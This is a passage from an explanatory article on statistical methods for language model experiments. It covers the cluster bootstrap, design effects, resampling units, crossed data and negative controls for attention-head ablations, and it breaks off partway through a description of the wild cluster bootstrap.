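# Cluster Bootstrap and Negative Controls in Language Model Experiments

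## What a language model experiment measures and where its uncertainty comes from

The cluster bootstrap is a method for computing error bars for data that come in related groups. A negative control is a comparison in which the effect under study should be absent, so any effect that appears there has another cause. Both ideas come from statistics and the experimental sciences, and researchers now apply them to large language models. These are programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time.

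In a typical experiment, researchers ask a model a set of questions, often several times each, then change something and ask them again. They may switch to a different model or disable one part of the same model, which is called ablation. After an ablation, they usually claim that accuracy fell by some number of points and that it fell because the disabled part does a particular job. An error bar shows the uncertainty in the size of the drop, but testing the explanation requires a control.

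### The data as a table

The results fit into a table with one row per question, one column per condition, and several responses in each cell. The example below uses invented numbers for four questions, with five responses per cell.

| Question | Intact model | Ablated model | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct | 0 |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | −40 points |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
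| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| All | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | −10 points |

The last column gives the paired difference, which is the gap between the two conditions on the same question. Subtracting within a question removes the effect of its difficulty, which both conditions share. The table contains forty responses but only four questions, and the entire ten-point drop comes from one question.

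Responses to the same question vary because the software draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities that the model computes for every possible next token. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities before each draw. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.7 and "false" 0.3, it answers "true" about seven times in ten at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it answers "true" every time, because the software always takes the most likely token.

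Lowering the temperature to remove variation in a model's answers also changes the quantity being measured. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a hypothetical true/false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly ranges evenly from one third to one across the questions. The model's expected score on this test is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0.

### Standard errors, intervals and the bootstrap

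The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score from one experiment and the average score over many repetitions. For *n* independent right-or-wrong scores with average *s*, it is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates it for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5/164), or about 4 percentage points.

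A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from roughly 42% to 58%. The 95% describes the procedure rather than this one interval. If researchers repeated the experiment many times with new problems of the same kind, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

The bootstrap produces an error bar without a formula. Efron (1979) described the method in *Bootstrap Methods*. The analyst treats the observed data as if they were the whole population and draws a new sample of the same size from them with replacement, so some observations appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recomputes the statistic on the new sample and repeats this process, nowadays a few thousand times. The spread of the recomputed values estimates the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% can serve as a confidence interval.

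For the HumanEval case, the bootstrap is like drawing 164 numbers from a bag of 82 ones and 82 zeros, putting each number back before the next draw. Over many repetitions, the averages of these draws scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The textbook formula gives the same result, as it does in Efron's simplest example, which is also a list of zeros and ones. Miller therefore considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, and useful only when the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Like the formula, the ordinary bootstrap assumes that the observations are independent draws.

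### Which questions, and which responses

Chance enters an evaluation at two points. The benchmark's builders chose its questions from many that would have served equally well, and the model gave only some of the responses it could have given. Wang calls the resulting variation data noise and prediction noise, respectively. Miller writes the score on question *i* as *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the model's average score on that question over endless repetitions and *ε*ᵢ is the random difference between a particular response's score and that average. If the intact model's true average on question 2 of the table is 0.8, any single response still scores either 1 or 0.

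Data noise is present even when a model's answers are deterministic. Wang gives an example with 100 true/false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Both models answer the same way every time, so rerunning the test would reproduce these totals. Across different sets of 100 similar questions, however, A's total would vary with a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of two is weak evidence that B is better. Some evaluators run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the totals as their only measure of noise, which omits the variation due to the choice of questions.

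The amount of variation between responses to the same question, relative to the variation between questions, differs from one set of questions to the next. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables of data) and "Formal Fallacies" (deciding whether an argument is valid). On the penguin questions, the models were more consistent from one response to the next, but their accuracy differed more from question to question. An evaluator would therefore learn less from repeating the penguin questions than from repeating the fallacy questions.

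Which source of chance belongs in the error bar depends on the estimand, the quantity that the experiment is meant to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February as NIST AI 800-3, separate two estimands that often go by the one name "accuracy":

- Benchmark accuracy is the expected accuracy on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Only the sampling of responses makes it uncertain.
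- Generalized accuracy is the expected accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark is taken to represent. The choice of questions counts as well.

If we asked the model each of the four questions in the table a thousand times, we would know its benchmark accuracy almost exactly. We would still be very uncertain about its generalized accuracy, because four questions provide little information about a population of questions, however often the model answers them.

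Whether two models differ significantly can depend on which accuracy is estimated. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks. On one of them, a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which has wider intervals. The usual calculation, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √*n*, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. An error bar is therefore hard to interpret unless the quantity it estimates is stated, even if it was calculated correctly.

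Benchmark accuracy is sometimes the right target. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with published questions and a list of specific open mathematics problems that one wants solved. Ablation studies are seldom like these examples. A researcher who says that part of a model handles repeated patterns means repeated patterns in general, not just the 200 prompts tested, so the uncertainty estimate should account for the choice of prompts.

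### The parts of a model and how researchers disable them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token of the text as a long list of numbers called its activations. In the usual picture, described by Li and Subramani (2026) in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a shared channel called the residual stream runs from the model's first layer to its last. Each part of the model reads from the stream, performs a computation and adds its output back, so that any later part can use the result.

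Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes heads in the model BERT that link verbs to their direct objects. It also covers induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, these heads make B more likely. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all.

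MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. A neuron is one unit in an MLP block, and its activation is a single number. Neurons far outnumber heads. Each model that Li and Subramani studied has between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

A list of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space defines a weighted sum of the activations, such as 0.6 times the third plus 0.8 times the tenth. This sum may track a property of the text that no single neuron tracks. To ablate a direction, a researcher subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it.

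Researchers intervene on these parts because observing them does not reliably show which ones affect the model's answer. An attention head can appear to focus on the right word while the answer depends on something else. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites Serrano and Smith (2019), who showed that attention patterns do not reliably indicate causal importance.

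Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the input at hand. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over many inputs.
- Resample ablation inserts the output that the component produced on another, randomly chosen input.

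Li and Janson use a prompt in which Mary and John visit a shop, ending with "Mary gave the apple to", which GPT-2 small completes with "John". Resample ablation of a head that carries names would replace the head's output with its output on another prompt, such as one about Tom and Anna. The model then loses the information about John and may also receive false information about Tom. Setting the output to zero avoids the false name, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary value that can push the model far from its normal range of activations. Mean and resampled values keep the model closer to that range. They also remove only what varies between the inputs, so shared information such as general grammar can remain.

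Li and Janson measured how much of the damage from ablation comes from the replacement value. For each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, they searched for the constant that harmed the model least on prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, the damage with that constant was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resample ablation. So on this task, most of the harm from ablating a typical component came from the replacement value rather than the loss of information.

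It also matters where the intervention is made. A step called the output projection mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) zeroes a head's slice of the numbers before this step. Zeroing a slice of equal size after it does not remove the head, because that slice contains a mixture of all the heads in the layer.

### What a negative control is

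Laboratory scientists have long used negative controls, which are versions of an experiment with the key ingredient left out. If the effect still appears, the ingredient did not cause it. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) brought the idea to epidemiology in *Negative Controls*. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the control must have no causal link with the exposure or outcome under study, and it must be open to the same sources of bias.

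Flu vaccination shows how a negative control works. Vaccinated older people go to hospital less often in winter, which could be because the vaccine works or because healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated. Before the flu season there is hardly any flu to prevent, so any apparent benefit then must come from something else. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people before and during the season, using data on about 140,000 people aged 65 and over in Manitoba, Canada. The vaccine looked more effective before the season than during it, a clear sign that the two groups differed in health from the start.

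The corresponding control for ablation is to disable randomly chosen components in the same way as the component the claim is about. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, for example, draws 1,000 random sets of five attention heads from the 144 in GPT-2 small.

### Two errors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and gets half of the 1,000 responses right. An analyst who uses 1,000 as the sample size gets a standard error of 1.6 points. But if the model is right all ten times on some questions and wrong all ten times on the others, the repeats add no information, and the standard error for generalized accuracy is 5 points. Real models fall somewhere between these cases. Miller warns against pooling the responses because several answers to one question are not independent draws. The cluster bootstrap instead resamples whole questions, each with all its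 responses.

The other error is to mistake general damage for evidence of a specific cause. Li and Subramani point out that removing any set of components reduces the network's capacity, so some loss of accuracy is likely even if the components have nothing to do with the task. They looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most to each of six tasks. Disabling these did more harm than disabling random sets of the same size and type, but disabling another task's components hurt performance on a task about as much as disabling its own. A researcher who tested only one task could have found a large fall in accuracy, with a correct and narrow interval around it, and still have been wrong to conclude that those components served that task in particular.

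## Why resampling goes by question: the theory of the cluster bootstrap

How much pooling understates an error bar depends on how alike the responses to one question are. A short calculation gives the exact amount.

### The variance of a mean over repeated questions

An experiment has *N* questions with *k* responses to each. The model's true average score varies from question to question, with variance σ²_B (B for "between"). Scores on the same question also vary around that question's average, and σ²_W (W for "within") is this variance averaged over the questions. With right-or-wrong scores, a question whose true average is *x* has a within-question variance of *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero if the model always gets the question right and 0.25, the maximum, if it gets it right half the time.

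The law of total variance splits the variance of a quantity into two parts: the variance of its averages across groups, and the average of its variances within groups. Here the groups are questions and the quantity is the mean of *k* responses to a randomly chosen question. The averages have variance σ²_B. The mean of *k* independent responses has a within-question variance of σ²_W/*k*. Adding the two gives the variance of one question's mean score, and averaging over *N* independently chosen questions divides it by *N*:

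variance of the overall mean = (σ²_B + σ²_W/*k*)/*N*

More responses per question shrink only the second term, whereas more questions shrink both.

The formula assumes that the questions are drawn independently from the population of interest and that the responses to any given question are independent of one another, as engineers at the job-search company Indeed explain in a July 2026 guide. A server that stores its first answer and returns it to every later request breaks the second assumption, because ten copies of an answer provide no more information than one.

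The intraclass correlation ρ is σ²_B as a share of the total variance, σ² = σ²_B + σ²_W. Writing the formula in terms of ρ gives

variance of the overall mean = σ²/(*Nk*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance the mean would have if all *Nk* responses were independent. The second is the design effect. Dividing *Nk* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent responses that would estimate the mean with the same precision. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, so the effective sample size is *Nk*. When ρ is 1, the design effect is *k* and the effective sample size falls to *N*, the number of questions.

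Suppose an invented evaluation has 100 questions, ten responses to each, an accuracy of 60% and ρ = 0.5. The total variance of a right-or-wrong score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An analyst who pools the responses gets a standard error of √(0.24/1,000), or 1.55 points. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the correct standard error is √5.5 times as large, or 3.63 points. This widens the 95% interval from about 57%–63% to about 53%–67%. The 1,000 responses give the same precision as about 182 independent ones.

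Keeping the accuracy and ρ the same, other designs would give these standard errors:

| Questions | Responses per question | Total responses | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.90 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.63 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.46 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.68 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.57 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.55 |

Going from ten responses per question to infinitely many gains less than 0.2 points, while spreading the same 1,000 responses over 200 questions gains almost a full point. In Indeed's guide, the interval with *k* responses per question is √((1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*) times as wide as with one response. This ratio can never fall below √ρ, which is 71% here.

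Miller considers a case where the true averages of the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is then 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, so ρ = (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3. Miller shows that using *K* responses per question multiplies the single-response variance by (1 + 2/*K*)/3, which is the general factor ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K* with ρ = 1/3. A second response removes a third of the variance, four responses remove half, and no number of responses removes more than two thirds.

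For some tests, an evaluator can reach that limit without repeated sampling. If the model answers a multiple-choice question in its first token, the evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the correct token as the score. That probability is the question's true average score, so σ²_W drops out. Miller recommends this method where possible, but it does not work when the model reasons in text before answering.

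The formula also gives the best way to divide a budget between adding questions and sampling more responses to each one. If adding a question costs *c* times as much as sampling one response, the variance for a given budget is smallest at *k* = √(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ) responses per question. For example, if ρ = 0.5 and a question costs 25 times as much as a response, the best *k* is 5. An evaluator who uses an existing benchmark in full can vary only *k*.

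### The clustered standard error

The design effect formula requires clusters of equal size and a value for ρ. Miller's formula for the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences, needs neither, because it works directly from the scores. For *n* scores *s*ᵢ with average *s̄*, it is

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

The sum adds up the cross-terms, which are the products for all ordered pairs of different scores in the same cluster. A product is positive if both scores are on the same side of the average and negative if they are on opposite sides. When the scores in a cluster are unrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel, so the naive standard error is about right. When the scores tend to be similar, the positive products outweigh the negative ones. For clusters of equal size, the expected total of the cross-terms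 accounts for exactly the (*k* − 1)ρ term in the design effect.

In the four-question table, the intact model got 5, 4, 1 and 0 responses right out of 5, an average of 0.5. Every response's score is therefore 0.5 above or below the average, and the product of two such deviations is +0.25 if the responses agree and −0.25 if they disagree. Questions 1 and 4 each have 20 ordered pairs of responses that all agree, so each adds 5 to the sum. Questions 2 and 3 each have 12 agreeing pairs and 8 disagreeing ones, so each adds 1. The total is 12, and dividing by 20² gives 0.03. Adding the naive variance, 0.25/20 = 0.0125, gives 0.0425, which raises the standard error from 11.2 to 20.6 points.

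### The cluster bootstrap, step by step

The cluster bootstrap gets the same information by simulation. For *N* questions, each with all its responses under all conditions, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw *N* questions at random with replacement.
2. For each drawn question, take all its responses in every condition, including any control ablations. A question drawn twice enters twice, as if it were two questions.
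3. Recompute the statistic of interest on this new data set.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several thousand times and keep each result.
5. Report the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

Suppose the first resample of the four-question table draws questions 2, 4, 2 and 1. The intact model then has 13 of 20 responses right and the ablated model 9 of 20, a difference of −20 points. Only question 2 shows a change, so the difference in every resample is −10 points times the number of times question 2 is drawn. It is not drawn in (3/4)⁴, or 32%, of resamples. The middle 95% of the results runs from −30 points to 0, but four questions are far too few to make this interval trustworthy.

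The method works because each observed question's mean score reflects both the question's true average and the luck of its *k* responses. The variance of the question means therefore estimates σ²_B + σ²_W/*k* without separating the two terms. For a plain average with the same number of responses per question, the bootstrap variance is the variance of the question means divided by *N*. The intact model's four means are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which again gives a standard error of 20.6 points.

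The bootstrap understates the variance by a fraction 1/*N* on average, because it computes the spread by dividing by *N* instead of *N* − 1. This bias is 1% with 100 questions and 25% with four.

Field and Welsh (2007), in *Bootstrapping clustered data*, examined whether bootstrap estimates of variance are consistent, meaning that they converge on the true variance as the data grow. In the random-effect model, which matches the derivation above, each cluster adds its own random shift to all its members. The cluster bootstrap was consistent under this model and under an alternative, the transformation model. A bootstrap that resamples residuals (what is left over after fitting a model) was consistent only under the transformation model.

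### Why the responses stay together

The hierarchical bootstrap resamples responses as well as questions. The analyst draws questions with replacement and then, for each drawn question, draws *k* responses with replacement from the *k* observed ones. This seems to imitate the experiment more faithfully than resampling questions alone, because chance affected both which questions were chosen and which responses the model gave.

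Redrawing the responses within each drawn question adds response noise to question means that already include it. The *k* responses to a question have an average variance of σ²_W(*k* − 1)/*k* around their own mean, and the mean of *k* fresh draws from them has a variance *k* times smaller. Each drawn question therefore contributes an extra σ²_W(*k* − 1)/*k*² on top of the original σ²_W/*k*. With ten responses per question, response noise contributes 1.9 times as much variance as it should.

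In the invented evaluation of 100 questions, hierarchical resampling raises the standard error only from 3.63 to 3.78 points, because most of the variance lies between questions. If ρ were 0, the standard error would rise from 1.55 to 2.14 points, making it 38% too large. Indeed's guide likewise concludes that hierarchical resampling "roughly double-counts" the variance within questions, and that the two methods converge as ρ approaches 1. The extra variance may not always do harm. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports simulations in which the hierarchical version was more accurate when each person in the data had written a moderate number of texts.

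### Keeping the conditions paired

Step 2 of the procedure keeps every condition with its question, which preserves the pairing between the intact and the ablated model. If the same questions are hard for both, a resample with many hard questions lowers both scores, and the difference between them barely changes. According to Miller, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 2Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B)/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions and *x*_A and *x*_B are the two models' true averages on a question. If these averages are evenly spread between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and the evaluator scores probabilities directly, pairing removes a third of the variance.

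The benefit is much greater in the four-question table because the two conditions are versions of one model, and question difficulty is very similar for both. Resampling the questions separately for the two conditions gives a standard error of 27.8 points for the ten-point drop, while resampling them together gives 8.7 points.

Responses from the intact and ablated models are paired only by question. The intact model's third response to a question has no counterpart among the ablated model's responses, so the order of each model's responses to a question doesn't matter.

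For a paired difference with *k* responses in each condition, the variance is

(ω² + (σ²_W,intact + σ²_W,ablated)/*k*)/*N*

where ω² is the variance of the true effect across questions. If an ablation lowers the model's true average by the same amount on every question, ω² is zero. Extra responses then keep narrowing the interval without any floor. If it ruins some questions and leaves the others alone, ω² is large and only more questions help much. A researcher who is planning an ablation experiment should therefore look at the intraclass correlation of the differences, which can be far from that of the scores themselves.

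### Choosing the unit

So far the question has been the unit of resampling because the questions were independent draws, but often they are not. Miller lists reading tests such as DROP and SQuAD, which ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM, which contains each of its school mathematics problems in many languages. DROP has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and the 2,500 questions in MGSM are translations of 250 originals. A model that misreads a passage may get all the questions on it wrong.

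The rule is to resample at the highest level at which the draws are independent. Each resampled passage keeps all its questions and their responses, so the resample preserves any dependence within the passage. The analyst does not have to model that dependence or even know about it.

Suppose the 100 questions in the invented evaluation came from 20 passages, with five questions on each, and a third of the variance between questions came from differences between passages. The between-question variance of 0.12 then splits into 0.04 for passages and 0.08 for questions on the same passage. The variance of the mean is (0.04 + 0.08/5 + 0.12/50)/20, which gives a standard error of 5.40 points. Resampling by question would give about 3.6 points, and pooling all the responses would give 1.55.

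Ablation experiments often have a cluster level that is easy to miss. Researchers commonly generate prompts by inserting different names and objects into a few sentence templates. If the ablation's effect depends on the template's wording, five hundred prompts built from twelve templates form twelve clusters.

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models can answer questions about tables that contain errors such as missing values or inconsistent formats. One comparison used 154 test instances. Many of these were the same question about the same table with a different type of error inserted, so the 154 instances came from 34 combinations of table and question, which came from 24 source tables. The researchers chose to resample the source tables.

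One experiment compared accuracy on tables with marked errors to accuracy on tables where people had already repaired the errors. With a tool that runs code, Qwen Plus was 41.6 points more accurate on the repaired tables, with an interval from 34.1 to 49.2. When it answered directly, the gain was 10.4 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 23.3, which includes zero.

Because the clusters differ in size, the resamples in step 3 contain different numbers of instances. A resample that includes the source tables with the most instances has more than 154 instances, and others have fewer. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the summed differences by the number of instances in each resample. This gives every instance the same weight in the estimate, as in a bootstrap that resamples individual instances.

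They also tested whether an error's position in the table affects its discovery. For this they resampled 29 combinations of table and question, even though these came from 21 source tables. By the rule above, the source table would have been the safer unit here too. The choice of unit may make little difference, though. When they compared two sets of instructions on a larger set of 313 instances, they tried both units. The gain of 6.4 points had an interval from 1.6 to 11.2 with source tables as clusters and from 1.0 to 11.7 with table–question combinations. Source tables, the higher unit, gave the slightly narrower interval, which can happen by chance with only a few dozen clusters.

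Resampling at a higher level leaves fewer clusters, which makes the variance estimate less reliable. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that standard tests can report too many false effects when there are only 5 to 30 clusters. An analyst can reasonably ignore a level that creates no correlation. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* discusses repeated measurements on patients in several hospitals. Measurements of the same patient almost certainly resemble each other, but the case for similarity between patients in the same hospital is less direct. For language model data, an analyst who is unsure which level to use can compute the interval at both and report the wider one.

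The unit to resample also depends on the claim. A claim about how a model performs across languages in general treats the tested languages as a sample. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured four models on XQuAD, a reading test available in several languages. The models' scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points between languages. Within a language, resampling the test questions and the models' answers together moved the score by 0.7 to 1.5 points on average. An interval based on questions alone would miss most of the uncertainty in a claim about languages in general.

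### When the same questions recur across models or runs

Passages contain questions and questions contain responses, so each level nests inside the one above. Other data are crossed, meaning they form a grid. If twenty models answer the same 500 questions, two scores can be alike because they share a question or because they share a model, so there is no single highest level to resample.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied this problem with film ratings, where each rating belongs to both a customer and a film. His model for the score in row *i* and column *j* is

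*X*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ is a shift common to the row, *b*ⱼ a shift common to the column, and *ε*ᵢⱼ the remaining noise, with variances σ²_A, σ²_B and σ²_E. (σ²_B now refers to columns.) With *n* observations in all, the true variance of the mean is

(ν_A σ²_A + ν_B σ²_B + σ²_E)/*n*

The quantity ν_A is the average number of observations that share a row with a given observation, counting itself, and ν_B is the same for columns. In the Netflix data that Owen used, these numbers were about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. A bootstrap that resamples single observations replaces both with 1, so it can greatly underestimate the variance.

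The pigeonhole bootstrap resamples rows and columns independently and keeps the cells where they meet. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives an example from an experiment in which participants respond to words. If a resample draws a participant twice and a word three times, each of that participant's responses to that word appears six times, so five such responses would make up 30 rows of the resample.

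The expected variance under this scheme is approximately

((ν_A + 2)σ²_A + (ν_B + 2)σ²_B + 3σ²_E)/*n*

The pigeonhole bootstrap overestimates the variance, but only slightly if both ν's are well above 2 and the leftover noise does not dominate. Owen cites a proof by McCullagh (2000) that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for crossed data, even for a plain average of a complete grid. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) later showed that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid in large samples for means and a broad class of other statistics.

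In an invented example, 50 people each run a model on 100 of 500 questions, so each question appears in ten runs and there are 5,000 scores. The variance is 0.10 between questions, 0.01 between runners (the people who wrote the prompts and ran the model) and 0.13 from everything else.

| What the analyst resamples | Approximate standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Single scores | 0.7 |
| Questions | 1.5 |
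| Runners | 1.5 |
| Questions and runners (pigeonhole) | 2.3 |
| True value | 2.1 |

Resampling only questions or only runners leaves out about half the variance. Variance between runners matters even though it is much smaller than the other two, because each runner's shift affects 100 scores at once. Owen notes that the pigeonhole variance exceeds the true variance by about twice the variance from resampling single scores. Subtracting that amount recovers the 2.1 points here, but can give a negative variance in other data.

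Ding (2026) analysed data with this structure in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* In a graduate computer science course, 53 runners each drew 50 responses per question. Their question sets overlapped and contained 394 distinct questions in total. Ding asked whether a model's agreement with itself across the 50 responses predicts that its majority answer is right. The main analysis resampled runners, then questions within each runner. This treats a question shared by two runners as two unrelated questions, so Ding added a second bootstrap that resampled questions and a check that left out one runner at a time.

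On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, agreement predicted correctness less well for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. When Ding resampled runners, the rank correlation was 0.18 lower, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.31. When he resampled questions, it was 0.15 lower, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.27. Both intervals narrowly exclude zero, but each allows fully for only one shared source of variation, either runners or questions. A pigeonhole bootstrap would have allowed for both at once and might well have given a wider interval. The runners may not have been independent either, since Ding mentions that classmates could have exchanged code or ideas.

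Crossed data do not always require crossed resampling. If the claim is only about the twenty models tested, the models are fixed and resampling the questions is enough. The same holds for an ablation study of one particular model.

### How many resamples, and which interval

Using more resamples reduces only the random error of the calculation and doesn't make up for having too few questions. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, each end of a percentile interval has a random error of about 2.7/√*B* standard errors with *B* resamples. With the standard error of 3.63 points from the invented evaluation, that is 0.3 points for 1,000 resamples and 0.1 for 10,000. Indeed's engineers used 5,000, Ding 1,000 and 2,000, and Zhang and colleagues 10,000 and 20,000. Since resampling doesn't require running the model again, 10,000 is usually practical.

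The percentile interval in step 5 is the simplest. With 1,000 resamples, its ends are the 25th and 975th values when sorted from lowest to highest. It works poorly for small samples and for scores near 0 or 100%. A model that answers every question correctly scores 100% in every resample, so the interval has zero width. Anglin proposes adding one or two made-up successes and the same number of made-up failures to the data before resampling, which keeps the interval from having zero width.

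The studentized interval, or bootstrap-*t*, accounts for the standard error itself being an estimate. For each resample, the analyst subtracts the original statistic from the resampled one and divides by that resample's standard error, which can be computed with Miller's clustered formula. The percentiles of these ratios replace the usual ±1.96. With few clusters, the percentiles tend to lie further from zero, which widens the interval. Cameron and colleagues investigated such procedures as a remedy for the false effects that arise with few clusters. The method fails if a resample has a standard error of zero, as happens for the difference in the four-question table whenever question 2 is not drawn.

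The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval uses the percentile method but adjusts the percentiles. One adjustment depends on the share of resampled values below the original estimate, which should be about half if there is no bias. The other corrects for skew, and the analyst estimates it by leaving out one cluster at a time and recomputing the statistic. Indeed's guide recommends BCa for nonlinear measures such as Cohen's kappa, which scores agreement beyond what chance would produce. BCa made no measurable difference for plain accuracy. The guide also warns that the two adjustments are least reliable for small, skewed data sets, where they are most needed.

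### The objection that a benchmark is not a random sample

This theory treats the questions as random draws from a wider population, but real benchmarks are seldom built that way. Their builders write or collect questions, discard the easy or ambiguous ones and publish the rest. Miller describes the wider population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. A critic may reply that it does not exist, in which case resampling the questions simulates a random draw that never happened.

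The critic is right only if the estimand is benchmark accuracy. The analyst should then keep every question and resample only the responses within each. The variance is σ²_W/(*Nk*), which gives a standard error of 1.10 points in the invented evaluation of 100 questions, compared with 3.63 for generalized accuracy. The pooled standard error of 1.55 points is too large for benchmark accuracy and much too small for generalized accuracy.

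Resampling responses within fixed questions requires several responses per question. With one response each, every resample is identical, so the estimated standard error is zero. With ten, it is about 5% too small. Multiplying by √(*k*/(*k* − 1)), where *k* is the number of responses per question, corrects this.

For generalized accuracy, the objection is weaker but still applies. Treating the questions as a random sample is the usual way to account for their selection. But if the selection is biased, the whole interval is in the wrong place, and no form of resampling can detect this. For curated test sets, Indeed's guide suggests a more modest interpretation of the interval, as a description of how sensitive the result is to the particular items included. This interpretation does not depend on an imaginary population, and it is often enough to support a claim.

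Ablation studies that generate their prompts from templates do draw them at random, but only from the sentences the templates can produce. A confidence interval from one template can be valid for that template and still provide no information about how the effect would change under another.

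## Simulation tests of the cluster bootstrap and its alternatives

A method for 95% intervals has the right coverage if about 95% of repeated experiments would give an interval that contains the true value. Researchers can't check this on a real benchmark because the experiment happens once and the true value, the generalized accuracy, depends on questions that nobody has written. Instead, they choose a true accuracy, simulate thousands of evaluations from it, calculate an interval for each, and count how many intervals contain the chosen value.

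With 2,000 artificial evaluations, an estimated coverage near 95% has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/2,000), or about half a percentage point, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The results also apply only to data like those simulated. For clustered data, the most important features to match are the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation ρ.

### Why few clusters make intervals too narrow

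The percentile interval from a cluster bootstrap has two faults when there are few clusters. It understates the variance by a fraction 1/*N* for *N* clusters, and it ignores the uncertainty in the estimated standard error. If the cluster means follow a bell curve, the resulting coverage can be calculated from Student's *t* distribution, which describes an average divided by its estimated standard error.

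| Clusters | Coverage of a nominal 95% percentile interval | Multiplier that should replace 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 94% | 2.01 |
| 100 | 95% | 1.98 |

For a plain average, an analyst can correct both faults by multiplying the bootstrap standard error by √(*N*/(*N* − 1)) and using the multiplier in the table's last column. Coverage can be lower than the table shows if the cluster means are skewed, as they often are when accuracy is high.

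According to Indeed's guide, Field and Welsh used far fewer clusters in their simulations than the guide used in its own, and found that the cluster bootstrap consistently underestimated the variance. They also found "excess variation" in the hierarchical bootstrap, which they call the two-stage bootstrap.

Economists encountered the problem in studies of policies that differ between a few dozen states. Cameron and colleagues tested several remedies, partly on an example from Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), who had assigned invented laws to American states, so that any effect found would be false. Cameron and colleagues report that standard tests with a nominal error rate of 5% could find false effects 10% of the time, and that their bootstrap methods could reduce the rate to 5%.

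One of these methods is the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster in every resample and changes signs at random instead. To test whether an ablation has an average effect of zero, the analyst does the following:

1. Calculate the average paired difference and divide it by its clustered standard error.
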